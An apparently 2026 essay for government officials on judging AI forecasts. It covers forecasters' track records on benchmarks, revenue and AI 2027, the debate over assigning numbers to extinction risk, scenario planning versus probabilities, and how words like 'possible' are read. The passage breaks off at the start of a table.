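Most of the errors are in the direction Todd describes, but the forecasts on FrontierMath were mixed. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI passed that before the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents answered months before Todd, yet they were off by less than one percentage point for the end of 2025. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI corrected errors in many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the scores for 2025 and 2026 may not be strictly comparable.

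Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro because the problem set changes. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, while the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for GPT-5.2 on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Both are far above the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026, and 33% is what that expert expected for the end of 2030. But the third-quarter set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, adding only two to the three that earlier models had solved between them, and three more solutions would raise its score from 33% to 53%.

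The time horizon forecast is closer to the result so far than Todd suggests. Todd, who predicted six hours, writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the result, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on May 8. That is above the public's median of 3 hours but not yet above the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. Those medians will probably be too low, since the longest published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and doubled within three weeks.

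Forecasters badly underestimated revenue. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI estimates the total at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even from Epoch AI's baseline, that would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much of AI as well. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI later reported that many of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions, which may have held scores down. The respondents also expected more public concern than there was. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters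 overestimated the pace of progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. An official therefore can't assume that forecasters always underestimate technology.

### A math problem that may have been solved

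The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected that in about 2054 AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the result and that validation could take several years.

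The researchers' forecast therefore looks about 28 years too late, but it hasn't resolved yet. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He scores 0.86 if the proof is correct, and 0.005 if it has a fatal flaw and nothing replaces it in time. If mathematicians don't confirm the proof until 2029, his score depends on whether the question was about finding a proof by 2027 or having it accepted by then.

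Todd thinks almost nobody saw the progress in math coming. One exception was former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who made a prediction in July 2025 that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Even if the proof fails, Todd's broader point is still supported by the hundreds of other open problems he cites, which AI had reportedly solved by October.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better than the survey, but on an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. If the event has happened, forecasts of 60%, 81% and 30% score 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49. Two forecasters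 who gave the same probability would get the same score, even if one expected the event in 2026 and the other in 2039.

### Grading the pace of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario gave specific values for specific months, so the pace of real events can be compared with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace on measurable predictions at about 65%. A July note raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

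Suppose the scenario placed an event in April 2027, two years after its publication. At 65% of the pace, the event would happen around May 2028. At 75% it would happen in December 2027, and at 90% in July 2027. The scenario was too fast at each of these rates, but by months rather than decades, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. (It followed its authors' most likely course of events, not their median.)

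The single percentage combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for its largest company at that point.

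AI 2027's writers graded their own forecast, and several of their choices affected the result. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of categories of predictions would have given 75% rather than 65%, and using the median of the individual predictions would have given 84%. The time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace of a central path from their model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* removed old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise from 65% may come from dropping questions such as SWE-bench Verified. The writers disclosed all of this, so readers can redo the calculation.

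Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, partly depends on guesswork. After publishing the scenario, the forecasters lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up had been in early 2025, and the measured pace fell partly because of that revision. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the forecasters, called the measure "more of an educated guess".

A pace also can't describe events that took a different course from the forecast. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Its authors think they would have heard if that had happened, and they call this part "more of a miss".

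### Company leaders and the 90% claim

The most disputed prediction by a company leader is one Amodei made on March 10, 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

The second half is a possibility claim, so it has no score. Some coverage made it sound like a prediction. According to a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), Amodei said that AI *will* be writing all code within the year. He didn't make that forecast, so grading him on the caption would misstate his record.

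The first half is a real prediction with a deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, so whether the prediction came true depends on how you interpret it.

| What "the code" means | Had AI written 90% of it by the deadline? |
|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | No |
| Code that Anthropic adds to its shared programs | Probably not: about half |
| The same, but only on some of Anthropic's teams | Probably yes |
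| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Perhaps |

The Information read the prediction most broadly. It asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction after six months, and Claude gave it an F. Greenblatt was more charitable and considered only Anthropic's code. About seven months after the prediction, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AIs were writing about 50% of the code across the company, based partly on private conversations with employees.

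By then Amodei had said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had happened "at least at some places" and called it a very weak criterion (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He complained that people had taken the prediction to mean that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary.

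Greenblatt also tried to score the prediction. He read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, with a 65% chance of success within six. On the company-wide reading, the forecast's Brier score is 0.42. He guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual result slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. Amodei's implied probability of a miss was 35%, so Greenblatt's must have been just over 70%. Greenblatt had predicted the miss but had not published a number, so his guess is partly hindsight.

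Greenblatt expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, month 14, was over 80% of approved code, which doesn't show whether the share had reached 90%. Still, Amodei's prediction was clearly closer to the truth than many people expected. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes marking the prediction's anniversary in a calendar in expectation of a laugh, but concludes that Amodei was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile".

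This fits Todd's rule that things company leaders promise within six months tend to happen in six to 18 months. An official can use the rule for claims about the next few products. Applying it to AGI would be risky, because the rule comes from a short period of unusually fast progress.

Other leaders' claims are even harder to grade. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said of one project that "in the next year probably … maybe half the development" would be done by AI (quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). "Probably" and "maybe" imply different probabilities, and outsiders can't easily measure what share of "development" AI does.

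Amodei made a more useful forecast in the same March 2025 conversation. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that the Nobel-level AI described in his 2024 essay would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years, which means by March 2029 at the latest. If he meant a 75% chance by that date, he will score 0.06 if the AI arrives and 0.56 if it doesn't.

### What a good record proves

The errors since 2025 are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress in math, coding and time horizons, and five misses with that shared cause are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected this assumption. But if progress slows, everyone who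 now relies on the faster trend will overestimate progress at the same time.

Another of his mistakes is easy to repeat. When AI improves at a steady rate, its score on a hard benchmark can take as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. Someone who sees a gain of two points in one year and predicts two more the next will forecast far too low a score.

Forecasting benchmarks is also a different skill from forecasting effects on society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. AI use at work grew a little faster than expected. Most people thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A labor ministry should give more weight to a forecaster's record on questions like these than to their record on FrontierMath.

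The most serious objection to using any of these records is that no AGI forecast has been tested. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Short-term results can't substitute for those tests. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what high scores mean for AGI, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was also unrelated to their views on the risk of human extinction and similar disasters.

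The first AGI forecasts to resolve may reveal little about who forecasts well. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. If this doesn't happen, they will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but everyone else who thought it unlikely will also score well. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

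A short-term record can still expose a bad forecaster, even if it can't identify a good one. If someone has called many events 80% likely and only half of them have happened, an official should doubt their 80% for AGI too. A forecaster can also publish intermediate predictions like those Greenblatt worked out for Anthropic. He has urged AI companies to publish such predictions for the next 3 to 12 months, with clear rules for deciding the outcome.

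In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and more than a third of all the predictions were for dates roughly 15 to 25 years away. This is a good reason not to accept a date just because an expert gives it. It is weaker evidence against today's forecasters, who can use measured trends and whose dates are more spread out, but nobody has yet shown that better data has made their AGI dates more accurate.

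Some people prefer to rely on superforecasters, who have proven skill at forecasting in general, and others on AI experts, who know the technology. In the 2022 tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, although experts did better on AI. Neither group is always more cautious. In the panel's spring 2026 questions, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. An official who can get forecasts from both groups should do so and look at the reasons where they differ.

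### Questions to put to a forecaster

An official can ask most of these in a single meeting. A forecaster with no track record can still answer the last three.

- Can I see every dated forecast you have made on this subject, including the ones that failed? A list of successes shows nothing, because anyone who makes enough predictions will have some.
- What probability did you give each one, and did you write it down at the time?
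- Who decided whether each forecast came true, and had you agreed the rule beforehand? If the forecaster did the grading, ask what they left out and whether another reasonable method would change the result.
- When you said 80%, how often did it happen? For fewer than about twenty forecasts, treat the answer as a rough indication.
- Would you have done better by extending the trend, or by assuming that nothing would change?
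- Did your misses have a common cause, and what have you changed since?
- Have you forecast how people would use AI, or only what it would be able to do?
- Where did this figure come from? Greenblatt distrusts Amodei's offhand remarks about Anthropic's code but believes precise statements in the company's technical documents, where more people check them.
- If your AGI date is right, what should we see in the next six to twelve months, and what result would make you move the date back?

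## Choosing between a probability, a range and a scenario

Those questions assume that the forecaster has given a number. Some researchers think that for certain AI risks nobody has a number worth giving, and that officials would be better off without one. Others describe several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them.

### The case against giving a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They were writing about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)". They point out that a probability has no authority by itself. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, an official would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor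 think officials should treat extinction estimates the same way.

A forecaster could point to past cases, as car insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a *reference class*. Extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

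A well-tested theory can make up for missing cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalents are models that compare available computing power with that of the human brain. Their assumptions are much less well supported, and they don't cover loss of control.

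That leaves personal judgment, which differs enormously from person to person. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

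A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet their Brier scores would be almost identical. The second scores worse only on events with a true probability below 1%, by an average of 0.01² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003. If such events make up 1% of the questions, the average difference across all questions is about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecasters answered different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions to show reliably who was better.

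The trillion figure depends on that setup. If both answered the same questions, and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Nobody can collect a thousand resolved questions about extinction, but smaller disasters are more promising. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters that AI might cause. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller disasters and score the forecasts about them, but good scores are only indirect evidence that forecasts about the largest disasters are accurate.

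Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, a government that bans the open release of AI models has to explain its decision to the people and companies that would have benefited from the release, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate is not enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

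### The replies

An official who rejects every number still has to guess how large a risk is. An official who does nothing about the risk is treating it as small, and calling it "negligible" is an estimate that nobody can check. The experiments on "possible" and "likely" described earlier show that a speaker and a listener can understand such words very differently.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is as skeptical as Narayanan and Kapoor, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that extinction forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, against the tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The two figures are for different events with deadlines a century apart, so cluelessness doesn't explain the whole gap. Véliz thinks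 the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, a comparison she could not have made if both groups had said only that a catastrophe was possible.

Numbers also let an official see a forecast change, and a government gives that up if it bars them from its briefings altogether. On Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on December 15, 2021, at 45% on January 28, 2022, and at 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. On January 28, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", which would have been equally true on all three dates. This example doesn't justify putting numbers on extinction forecasts, since history contains many invasions but no extinctions caused by AI.

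A reader of the original essay raised a harder objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

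Their defense is that only people who offer high estimates bear the burden of proof, because governments use those estimates to justify limits on freedom. Whether that is convincing depends on one's view of government. Someone who thinks a state's first duty is to protect its citizens from disaster would ask both sides for reasons.

To choose a policy, an official needs to know how much it would change the risk, and so needs a baseline estimate of the risk without it. For an asteroid, the obvious baseline is that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such obvious baseline, because companies would do some safety work without the policy, partly because they need controllable systems to sell. Two people can therefore both put the risk at 10% while assuming very different amounts of safety work.

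### How far the objection applies to capability milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend the argument to milestones. In their 2024 essay, they call forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects "more achievable and meaningful". When AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, they added a preface saying that being quantitative about forecasts is generally good. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

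Most of their objections are much weaker for a milestone such as completing month-long software tasks. Forecasters can use a measured trend and the dates of earlier milestones, and they can show their calculation, as in the worked estimate above. An event forecast at 30% isn't rare, and many forecasts for the next year or two can be scored in time to be useful.

Forecasters still lack a theory for predicting when a trend will end. Bengio and colleagues explain that *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to its size and computing power, are patterns in past data and may break down at larger scales. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, although progress on other tasks had been gradual.

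The objection therefore gets stronger as a milestone gets further from anything people have measured. Forecasters disagree more about an AI that does all of a company's research than about next year's benchmark scores, which are close to existing data. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. A gap of two and a half times is awkward for a planner, but in the extinction forecasts, the estimates of a cautious superforecaster and a worried AI expert differed by a factor of at least 100.

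The milestones that are easiest to score may not matter to an official. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in math, physics and computer science.

### Scenarios without probabilities

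A government can also prepare for several futures without deciding how likely each is. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than build a plan around a single date. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack on the scale of 9/11 without first agreeing on the odds. They look for plausible contingencies that would have serious consequences and have not received enough preparation. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way.

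Their advice rests on an analogy with defense, and they don't test whether scenarios have led to better decisions about AI. They think trends in computing power and investment contain information about the near future, so they don't reject prediction. They disclose that language models wrote most of the report's prose, with humans directing and checking the work.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has published the fullest set of AI scenarios for governments. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths and call all of them plausible.

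| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

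Bengio and colleagues use the same four scenarios in the International AI Safety Report and write that experts have little consensus on which is most likely.

The OECD paper explicitly assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. Near the end, however, it reports interviews with nine experts, whose expectations for AI performance in 2030 matched the middle two scenarios, "slows" and "continues". All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had low confidence in their predictions. Still, an official who reads only the executive summary sees four scenarios presented equally and doesn't learn that the experts leaned toward two of them.

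Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025. METR's 50% time horizon for the best model it had measured then rose from about five hours in November to at least 16 hours the following March. That is evidence against a stall at 2025 levels, but the paper gives a reader no way to say how much. Suppose an official had started with 25% on each scenario and thought these results ten times less likely under "stalls" than under the other three. The probability of "stalls" would fall to:

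(25% × 0.1) ÷ (25% × 0.1 + 75%) = about 3%

Progress could still level off later, at a higher level, and an official would have to give that outcome its own share.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) places estimates of likelihood outside its scope and says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve all uncertainty. Its team first built the scenarios in 2023 from five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative.

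This method is good for testing a policy because it is designed to find futures that would strain the policy in different ways. The scenarios also assume no new action by the UK government, so a department can add its own measure and see what changes. But the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't measure how likely that kind is. In the 2026 edition, AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, which a hurried reader might mistake for a 40% chance of a slowdown.

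The writers could not avoid judgments of likelihood either. AI progress doesn't stop in any of the five scenarios, and one of the key findings is that capabilities "will continue to increase". The writers chose the five from 32 possible futures, so they must have judged some of the others too unlikely or not interesting enough to include, but the reader can't tell which reason applied.

### What climate scientists learned

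Climate scientists argued about the same choice in 2001. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had just published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six computer models. The IPCC defended scenarios as a way to study systems that are inherently unpredictable or that scientists don't understand well.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued that the world first had to assess how likely dangerous warming was. He feared that if experts didn't provide the odds, people who knew less would invent them. He also used scenarios. In *The worst-case scenario*, he explores a world with about two and a half times today's concentration of carbon dioxide, and recalls briefing a US senator in 1988 about climate surprises whose details nobody could yet describe.

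Two months after Schneider's 2001 article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the outcomes and not guess the most likely one. Nebojsa Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios. A good argument for refusing to assign probabilities is that future emissions depend on what governments decide, so a probability given to a government is partly a forecast of its own behavior. The same is true of AI forecasts that already assume a policy.

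The IPCC's fourth assessment reported that probabilistic descriptions of future climate and economic conditions were becoming more available. Emissions scenarios mostly continued to come without probabilities, and such scenarios can be misread. RCP8.5, for example, was designed as a high-end case, a world with very high emissions, but many researchers, officials and journalists came to call it "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction of what happens if nobody acts.

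Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 requires a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which had become increasingly implausible, and asked for scenarios to come with probabilities. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year. They calculated that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within about 1% of the scenario's, and that it was still the best match up to mid-century under the policies of the time.

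The two claims are compatible, since emissions can follow a path for decades and then leave it. A researcher who studies floods in 2040 might reasonably use RCP8.5, while one who studies the year 2100 should be warier. But the dispute was entirely about how likely the scenario was. Its designers had not stated a likelihood, and people had inferred one from its label. *The problems with climate scenarios, and how to fix them* likewise argues, more broadly, that policymakers and investors need to know both what can happen and how likely it is, and that current scenarios provide only the first.

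Readers could easily misjudge the likelihood of AI scenarios in the same way. Some of these scenarios draw directly on climate research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the IPCC's socioeconomic pathways as one of its models. The OECD's "progress continues" scenario sounds like the default, so someone writing a briefing could soon treat month-long autonomous work by 2030 as the expected outcome. An official could make the opposite mistake with "Take-Off", the UK's most extreme scenario, and assume it is a remote worst case because it is listed last.

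### Giving a range

A forecaster who distrusts a single number but has some evidence can give a range of probabilities. For the imaginary milestone M, this might be "20 to 40% by the end of 2028" instead of 30%.

The range can mean several things, and the forecaster should say which. One group of experts may have said 20% and another 40%, as with the 8% and 20% in the pilot study, in which case the official should find out why the groups disagree. A single forecaster may have got 20% from a slow trend and 40% from a fast one. Or the forecaster's estimate may be 30% today, and next year's evidence could plausibly move it to either end. An official who can delay the decision may then learn something by waiting.

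A range shows how firm the estimate is more accurately than a bare 30% does, but it loses some of what makes numbers useful.

A range of 20% to 40% is harder to score than a single probability. If M arrives by the end of 2028, a forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 and a forecast of 40% has a score of 0.36, where lower is better. The forecaster can therefore point to the 40% if M arrives and to the 20% if it does not. Stating a central figure in advance prevents this.

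Ranges also widen quickly in relative terms when an official combines them. Suppose a threat requires M and two further steps, each with a 20 to 40% chance once the previous steps have happened. The chance of all three is between 0.2³ and 0.4³, or 0.8% and 6.4%, so the top of the range is now eight times the bottom rather than twice.

Readers can quote whichever end of a range they prefer. Given 20–40%, a minister who wants a new agency will quote "as much as 40%", and a finance ministry will quote "as little as 20%". A range that extends to both sides of 50% also doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not. For example, AI Futures Project's 35–65% for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 includes both "probably not" and "probably".

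An official learns little more from a very wide range than from the word "possible". A range of 2 to 90%, for example, rules out little, so a forecaster who can't narrow it would do better to describe what the outcome depends on.

### Which form suits which evidence

The choice should depend on how far the available evidence narrows the answer. The cutoffs in the table are rules of thumb.

| What the forecaster has | What to give the official |
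|---|---|
| A well-defined milestone, plus a base rate or measured trend that covers it | One probability, with a date |
| Several defensible methods whose answers differ by up to about three times | A central figure and a range, with the reason for each end |
| A route that someone has described and checked, but estimates that differ tenfold or more | A scenario, with a sentence about its likelihood |
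| No route, only the absence of a known barrier | A statement that the outcome is not ruled out |

If the estimates differ by a factor of three to ten, the official should see each one separately, with its source. When the probabilities are high, it makes more sense to compare the chances that the event *won't* happen. Estimates of 90% and 99% look close, but they imply a 10% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, which is a tenfold difference.

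A benchmark score for next year belongs in the first row. Month-long software work by 2029 belongs in the second, because the forecast depends on which growth rate continues and whether test results carry over to real jobs. The extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament belong in the third, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest. An official may still have to act on a small or unknown probability there if the possible harm is large enough.

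The same subject can need more than one form. An agency might give a probability that AI will be able to do a month of software work by a given date, and then use scenarios to describe what criminals or foreign governments would do with that ability, since there is far less evidence about the second question.

The sentence about likelihood in the third row matters most, because readers will make their own guess if it is missing. It doesn't have to contain a number. The OECD report could have added this sentence below its list of four scenarios: "The experts we interviewed mostly expected something like the second or third, with low confidence."

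## Wording a forecast for policymakers

A sentence about likelihood helps officials only if they read it the way the writer meant it, and they can easily misread it. In March 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, assessed whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia within the year and called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that he personally thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the planning chief, who had assumed they were much lower.

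Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Each gave a different figure, from 20% to 80%. Some thought an attack unlikely and others thought it would probably happen, but they had all agreed on the sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on the odds.

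Ten years later, in early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used a similar phrase when they reported that a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who led their review, later said he had meant odds of roughly three to one against. The assessment reached President Kennedy, who approved a revised plan, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles at the Bay of Pigs within three days. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the landing if the review had stated the odds.

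Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart that gave each of five terms a number. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They left "possible" off the chart and reserved it for important outcomes whose odds nobody could estimate. They also banned all modifiers of the word, such as "serious" and "distinct". Kent wrote that it is possible for any of ten horses at a racetrack to win, even one with three legs. He hoped that "possible" on its own would prompt readers to make a contingency plan, provided that analysts didn't use the word for trivial matters.

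Kent treated "could" as a synonym for "possible", but noticed that analysts also used it to describe an ability. "The Soviets could develop this radar" might mean only that they had the skill to do so, not that they were trying. Statements about AI have the same ambiguity. "The model could design a toxin" may mean that it has this ability today, or only that nobody has ruled it out. A writer who means that the model has the ability can say "is able to" and cite the test that showed it.

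### Where "possible" stands on official scales

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart, and the CIA never printed it in its estimates. Governments have since adopted similar scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven bands in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The bands run from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven bands, but with gaps between them. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) uses overlapping ranges, in which "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%.

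The table applies each scale to the forecast for the imaginary milestone M.

| Forecast or word | Kent's chart | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2027 | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 30% by the end of 2028 | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 50% by the end of 2030 | Chances about even | Roughly even chance | No term | About as likely as not |
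| 70% by the end of 2035 | Probable | Likely | Likely or probable | Likely |
| "Possible" | No odds available | No place | Only in "realistic possibility" (about 40% to under 50%) | No place |
| "Could" | Same as "possible" | No place | No place | No place |

None of the three modern scales includes "possible" or "could" on its own. The UK government guidance also warns analysts against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgment but don't make clear what it is.

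The British term "realistic possibility" needs care, because other British documents use similar words for very different odds. According to a description of the national risk assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk must be a "credible possibility" to be included, which generally means at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The bottom of the "realistic" band is 40,000 times higher. On an older UK government scale for terrorist threats, an attack was "possible, but not likely" at one level and "a strong possibility" at the next level up. An official who moves between departments could reasonably misread these terms.

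Even a well-defined word can hide a large change in a forecast. In the US directive, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 20% to 45%. If an agency's estimate for M by the end of 2028 doubled from 22% to 44%, the word in the briefing would still be "unlikely".

### How readers take words and numbers

Around the time of Kent's essay, Wark, another CIA author, tested how officials understood such words. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They assigned a probability to each of 41 expressions, in steps of ten percentage points. Wark counted a term as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of a group came within ten points of that group's most common answer.

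| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within ten points (analysts / policy officers) |
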